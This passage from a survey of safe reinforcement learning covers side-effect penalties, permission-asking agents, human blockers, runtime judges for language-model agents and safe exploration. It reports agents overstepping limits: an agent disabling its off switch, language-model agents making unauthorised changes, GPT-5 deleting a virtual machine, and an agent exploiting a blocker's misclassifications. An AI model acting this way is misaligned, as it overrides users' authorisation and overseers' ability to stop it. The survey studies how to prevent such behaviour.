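Even a danger score that predicted every crash perfectly could not have given the multiplier a useful warning, because averaging over 20,000 steps removes information about when events happened. On the racing track, with η = 0.01 and an average danger score of 0.624, the extra term was also tiny, at about 0.001 compared with a typical gap of about 15 between the cost and its limit. The bonus reward is therefore the main difference between the two methods, but the experiments do not show which part of it helped in the hard setting.

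The racing track also shows that a safety score can mislead. No car completed the first stage of the route in 1,000 test episodes, and a policy's average cost rose almost exactly in line with how far its car drove, so a car that barely moved looked safe. Whether CLIP agents looked safer than a baseline also depended on which baseline was used. They had catastrophes in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 18.3% for one baseline and 2.5% for another whose settings matched theirs more closely.

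### Written rules for language-model agents

Language models that act as agents, for example by running programs or sending emails, already get many of their rules in plain English. A developer can use a written rule during training, as a check while the agent is running, or both.

During training, a judge, often another language model, reads the rule and the agent's behaviour and turns them into a training signal. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model decides which of two responses better follows a written principle, and these decisions replace human comparisons. A constrained version resembles Safe RLHF, except that the cost comes from a written rule. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) formulates this as a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the text so far,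 an action adds the next piece of text, and each rule, such as "Do not reveal private data", has its own cost function, threshold and Lagrange multiplier.

Chua and colleagues also want to discover unwritten rules. They learn a reward and several cost functions from examples of good and bad behaviour. In a text game, a bad example might be drinking a poisonous potion and dying. Bad examples can reveal hazards that safe demonstrations never encounter, but somebody has to collect them first. They report fewer violations after the danger zones moved in a simple text-based navigation game, and no violations when they used the learned constraints to fine-tune a small language model. These results are a proof of concept, since moving around a small map is much easier than judging whether an email reveals something private. A learned constraint may also be a neural network that outputs a score,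 in which case nobody can read it as a sentence.

Training on a rule makes violations less likely but still possible. A runtime check adds protection by examining each action before it takes effect, as a shield does. Some of these checks need no language model. "Write only in the project folder" can become a file permission, which the operating system enforces every time. "Do not reveal private data" is harder to check, because the same address is private when a stranger asks for it but not when the customer who lives there does, so a judge needs information about who is asking and why.

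This kind of judging is difficult when violations are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one of them breaks the rule. A judge that catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of permitted actions would raise about 21 alarms a day, about 20 of them false. Stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If a person reviews the alarms instead, they may start approving the flagged actions out of habit.

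The judge also needs the agent's history. An agent might read a customer's address, copy it into a spreadsheet and, an hour later, upload the spreadsheet to a public website. Each action could look harmless on its own, just as a picture of the robot in the kitchen doesn't show that it came from the isolation ward. A judge that reads the whole record could connect these actions, but checking each action would take more computation, and the judge may miss details in a long record.

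Using the same judge for training and the runtime check saves effort but weakens the protection. If the judge wrongly accepts a violation during training, the agent may learn that behaviour, and the runtime check will accept it too. A different judge, or a plain file permission where one is possible, has a better chance of stopping the violation.

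## Acting cautiously without a written constraint

A file permission protects only the folders somebody thought to list. Some methods try to do without the list by giving the agent a general rule of caution, such as changing as little as possible, asking before it changes anything new, or staying close to what it knows is safe. These rules could cover hazards that nobody mentioned, but each of them needs other information from the designer.

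### Penalties on side effects

Suppose a robot has to cross a room and a vase stands on the shortest route. Nobody mentioned the vase, so neither the reward nor any cost function includes it. A *side-effect penalty* reduces the reward according to how much the robot has changed its surroundings:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here s′ is the *baseline* state, d measures how far the present state deviates from it, and β is the penalty weight.

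Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by what the agent can still reach. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y in any number of steps, and 0 if it cannot. *Relative reachability* is then

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big),$$

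which is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Walking across the room loses nothing, because the robot can walk back. Breaking the vase loses every state in which the vase is whole. An older measure considered only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

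Suppose the room is a three-by-three grid with the vase in the centre. The robot starts in the middle of the left side and must reach the middle of the right side. Reaching the goal adds 1 to its reward and ends the episode, and each move subtracts 0.1. Driving over the vase takes two moves and earns 0.8, while going round it takes four and earns 0.6, so without a penalty the robot breaks the vase.

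This world has 17 states, eight with the vase whole and the robot in one of the outer squares, and nine with the vase broken. Breaking the vase makes the first eight unreachable, a deviation of 8/17, or about 0.47. The weight needed to protect the vase depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the designer compares the room with | Weight needed to protect the vase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
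| Starting state | The room when the robot started | Above 0.21 | The robot may stop other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The room if the robot had never acted | Above 0.21 | The robot may undo its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The room if the robot had skipped its last action | Above 0.43 | The penalty can miss delayed effects |

With the first two baselines, the robot receives a penalty for the broken vase after both moves. With the stepwise baseline, it receives the penalty only once, when the vase breaks, so the weight has to be twice as large.

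The baselines differ more when other things in the room can change. A robot with the starting-state baseline receives a penalty at every step after the owner throws the vase away, which gives it a reason to stop the owner. Krakovna and colleagues saw this in a simulated restaurant, where agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

The inaction baseline avoids that problem because the vase would have been lost anyway. But if the robot's job is to rescue the vase from the bin, the rescued vase differs from the baseline for as long as it survives, so the robot may collect its reward and then throw the vase away. In a similar test with a vase on a conveyor belt, several versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off the belt and then put it back.

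The stepwise baseline prevents both kinds of behaviour, but it can miss a vase that breaks two steps after the robot puts it on a belt. To catch this, the agent has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing for a while after each possible action, which requires a model of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model. They also point out that doing nothing can be a poor standard of comparison. If a self-driving car on a winding road would crash without steering, it receives no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it too.

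*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, considers rewards that the agent could earn instead of states that it could reach. The designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent receives

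$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, so a random set of goals can substitute for the one the designer forgot to state. In small grid environments, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effects.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage actions such as disabling an off switch. An agent that disables the switch can earn more of every kind of reward than an agent that somebody turns off. AUP with a perfect model of the environment passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, including one that required it to leave the off switch alone. A version that learned without a model passed the other four but disabled the switch.

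### How large should the penalty be?

In the three-by-three room, any weight above 0.43 protects the vase under all three baselines, and a larger weight does no harm because the robot can still go around it. If walls fill the squares above and below the vase, so that it stands in the only doorway, there are 13 states, and breaking the vase puts three of them out of reach. The deviation is then 3/13, or about 0.23, half of what it was for the same vase in the open room, because relative reachability counts states without regard to what people value in them.

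With the stepwise baseline, the robot breaks the vase if the penalty weight is below about 3.5 and stays where it is if the weight is higher. The right choice depends on how valuable the vase is, which the penalty doesn't take into account.

In AUP, a weight λ that is too large stops the agent from finishing. Once an episode ends, the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never ends the episode by reaching the goal, while with a very small λ the side effects return. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight until the agent does its job, which in the doorway example would mean lowering it until the robot breaks the vase.

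Krakovna and colleagues instead tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. This is a fair way to compare penalties in research, but a designer who has not thought of the vase has no such measure.

### Penalties in larger environments

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which means 289 pairs in the small room but a billion billion in a world with a billion states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a test environment for side effects, concluded that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anybody could apply them to large, changing worlds.

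SafeLife is a game on a large grid where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures how much it disturbs green patterns. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using a single auxiliary reward. They let the agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward.

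In four tasks, the side-effect scores were 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of those of an agent without the penalty. The agent earned at least as much task reward in three of the tasks and less in the other. This is good evidence that the idea works outside tiny grids, though the agents still disturbed many patterns and were tested in environments they had trained in. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state reduced side effects further in two tasks, but an agent with that penalty usually earned nothing in a task where new cells kept appearing at random. AUP also remained sensitive to the penalty's weight. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

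A recent version of AUP works with language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary rewards with any set of scores qᵢ, such as ratings from smaller language models. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is and a₀ is a safe default action. After each step, the method adjusts the weight by

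$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here ℓ is the harm observed at that step, from 0 to 1; α is the permitted average harm; and η is the step size. If α and η are both 0.1, one full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so the weight stays level if one step in ten is a full violation. The Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier in much the same way.

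They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with human labels for 13 kinds of unethical behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each action on criteria such as harm and honesty. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
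| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets, and the loosest target did not reduce reward. The theory's guarantee on violation rates holds only in the long run. For example, if a weight of 1 were enough to make the agent always choose the default, and the weight started at 0, the upper bound on the violation rate after 100 steps with η = 0.1 would be 11 percentage points above the target.

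The method scales by relying on much of what a side-effect penalty was supposed to avoid. The default action was the one with the fewest violations. The weight could adjust only because a language model counted violations using the benchmark's 13 categories, so a harm outside them would not have raised the weight. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a safe default can be hard to choose, that information about harm may arrive late or come from an unreliable judge, and that a limit on the average rate is poorly suited to very rare disasters.

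### Asking which changes are allowed

A robot that finds a vase in a doorway could also ask somebody for permission to move it. In 2018, Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh worked out how an agent can choose what to ask. The agent represents the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a box is in its place. It knows that it may change some of these features, and it treats changing any of the others as forbidden until a person gives permission.

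People have limited patience, so the agent should choose the question that leaves the smallest possible loss in the worst case. If u is the set of changes that the person would really allow, the agent picks the question q that achieves

$$\min_q\;\max_u\;\big[V^*(u)-V(q,u)\big],$$

where V* is the value of the best plan that the person would allow, and V is the value of the best plan that the agent knows is allowed after hearing the answer. The difference is called *regret*.

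For example, a robot might have three plans. Crossing the carpet is worth 10, moving the box is worth 7, and a long detour that changes nothing is worth 4. The robot may ask about one feature.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I cross the carpet? | Regret 0 | Regret up to 3, if moving the box was allowed | 3 |
| May I move the box? | Regret up to 3, if crossing the carpet was allowed | Regret up to 6, if crossing the carpet was allowed | 6 |

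The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. Asking about the box has a worst case of 6, the same as asking nothing, so it does not improve the worst case. The choice becomes harder to compute with more features. If 20 features are unknown and the robot may ask about three, it has 1,140 possible sets of three to choose from.

The 2018 study examined the quality of such questions and the time needed to compute them, so it does not show how much human labour a real deployment would take. In a 2020 follow-up, the same researchers considered agents that have no plan that uses only permitted changes. Such an agent has to ask before it can act, and their algorithm tries to ask about as few features as possible.

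The rule never permits an unapproved change to a listed feature, so it protects those features more strongly than a penalty does. But somebody has to list the features, and the agent must be able to predict which of them each plan would change. If no feature represents the vase, the robot will break it without asking. Krakovna and colleagues consider the approach promising, but for this reason they do not yet consider it general.

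Language models that use software face the same choice between asking and acting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. The models made a change outside this list in 15.2% of runs. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

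The problem was worst when the request was ambiguous, for example when a user asked a model to forward an email and two emails had the same subject. The models' instructions told them to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they changed something without asking. In a smaller test with three models and 115 tasks, a policy of confirming changes first reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

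These are large improvements, but the remaining violations matter when a change is irreversible. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine during tests on a cloud service. It is also not always clear when an agent should ask. Human reviewers in *Task Success Is Not Enough* agreed that a question was necessary in only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they checked.

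### Learning from a person who blocks actions

A person can watch the agent and stop it instead of answering questions in advance. William Saunders and others tested this in *Trial without Error* (2018). While the agent learned to play Atari video games, a person looked at each action before it took effect and blocked those that would cause a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a classifier on the person's decisions, and the classifier did the blocking for the rest of the training.

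The person oversaw the agent for about four hours. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. It prevented some of the more complicated catastrophes, but the agent found situations that the blocker misclassified. Learned cost models have the same weakness, but a blocker can at least act before the harm happens.

Saunders and his co-authors concluded that their method would need too much labour in more demanding environments. Some simple arithmetic shows why. If the classifier needs n examples of dangerous actions and the agent attempts one in a fraction ρ of its steps, the person has to watch about

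$$\frac{n}{\rho}$$

steps. With 500 examples and one dangerous attempt in 10,000 steps, that is 5 million steps, or nearly 1,400 hours at one step per second. As the agent learns to avoid the danger, it attempts fewer dangerous actions, so further examples take even longer to collect.

The method does not require a written rule, because the person can recognise a hazard on sight. But they must notice the hazard in time and have a safe action to substitute. An observer would probably stop the robot from breaking the vase, but might not stop it from blocking a ventilation grille if the room takes an hour to overheat. Krakovna and colleagues also doubt that an agent will learn to be cautious in general unless people oversee it in many different settings. They suggest combining oversight with a side-effect penalty to reduce the human input needed.

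### Expanding a known safe set

Sometimes the agent can measure a cost but cannot predict it, like the robot with a slip sensor in an earlier section. The robot needs to explore without driving onto a floor that is too slippery. One solution is to start in an area known to be safe and expand it gradually.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives a prediction for every point along with a measure of uncertainty, which is small near past measurements and larger further away. From these, the agent calculates an upper bound u(x) on the cost at a point x. If the designer knows that the cost changes by at most L per metre, then

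$$c(x')\le u(x)+L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for any other point x′, and the agent may go wherever the right-hand side stays within the limit.

Suppose the limit on slip is 0.5. At the start, the sensor reads 0.2, and the upper bound is 0.25 after allowing for measurement error. If slip changes by at most 0.1 per metre, every point within 2.5 metres is safe. The robot drives to the edge of this area, where the sensor reads 0.3 and the upper bound is 0.35, so it can go another 1.5 metres. It continues until it can no longer show that any new point is safe.

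An oil spill with a sharp edge would break the smoothness assumption, and the robot could drive straight into it. A more cautious value of L makes that less likely but shrinks every step. The robot must also be able to get back from each new point, since it could get stuck on a dry patch at the bottom of a steep ramp. If a wet strip divides the floor, the robot never reaches the dry area beyond it. Wachi and colleagues cite work of this kind from 2015 and 2016 aimed at uses such as planetary exploration and medical treatment, where every step has to satisfy the limit.

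Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to whole policies. In their problem, the cost function and the limit d are given, but the agent does not know how its actions change the state. Their method works as follows:

1. It draws M possible models of the environment from a Gaussian process.
2. It looks for a policy whose expected cost stays slightly below the limit in every one of these models:

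$$J_C(\pi;f_m)\le d-\Delta\qquad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M.$$

3. It requires the policy to visit situations that the models are sufficiently uncertain about, so that the agent learns something.
4. It runs the policy, uses the new data to correct the models, and repeats. As the models come to agree, more policies pass the test.
5. It stops exploring when no safe policy would teach it enough.

The margin Δ allows for error in even the best of the sampled models. Under the paper's assumptions, every policy the agent tries satisfies the limit with high probability. The designer has to supply a rough model of the environment and a bound on its error, which also limits how abruptly the true behaviour can differ from the model. At least one policy must be safe under every model within that bound. The agent is sure to find a nearly optimal policy only among those it can reach through a continuous series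 of safe policies, so it may miss a better one.

The guarantee becomes expensive as the state gets larger. If each sampled model has a probability p of being close enough to the truth, having at least one good sample with 95% probability takes

$$M\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. In the theory, p shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. If it were 0.1 for one quantity, the method would need 29 samples, but for ten quantities it would need about 30 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

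They tested the method with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The method stayed within the limit throughout training and earned nearly the best possible reward, while a version that used only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. They then replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks to drive a real remote-controlled race car around an obstacle made of tyres. The controller received 45 numbers in each observation and made 60 decisions a second. In three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. This is encouraging evidence that the approach works beyond small simulations, although the formal guarantee does not cover the neural networks, and the starting policy came from earlier recordings of the real car.

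The limit applied to average cost, which the researchers defined as the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. So they already knew what the car should avoid and how to measure it. To make the car avoid a vase elsewhere on the track as well, they would have had to add a term for it to the cost.
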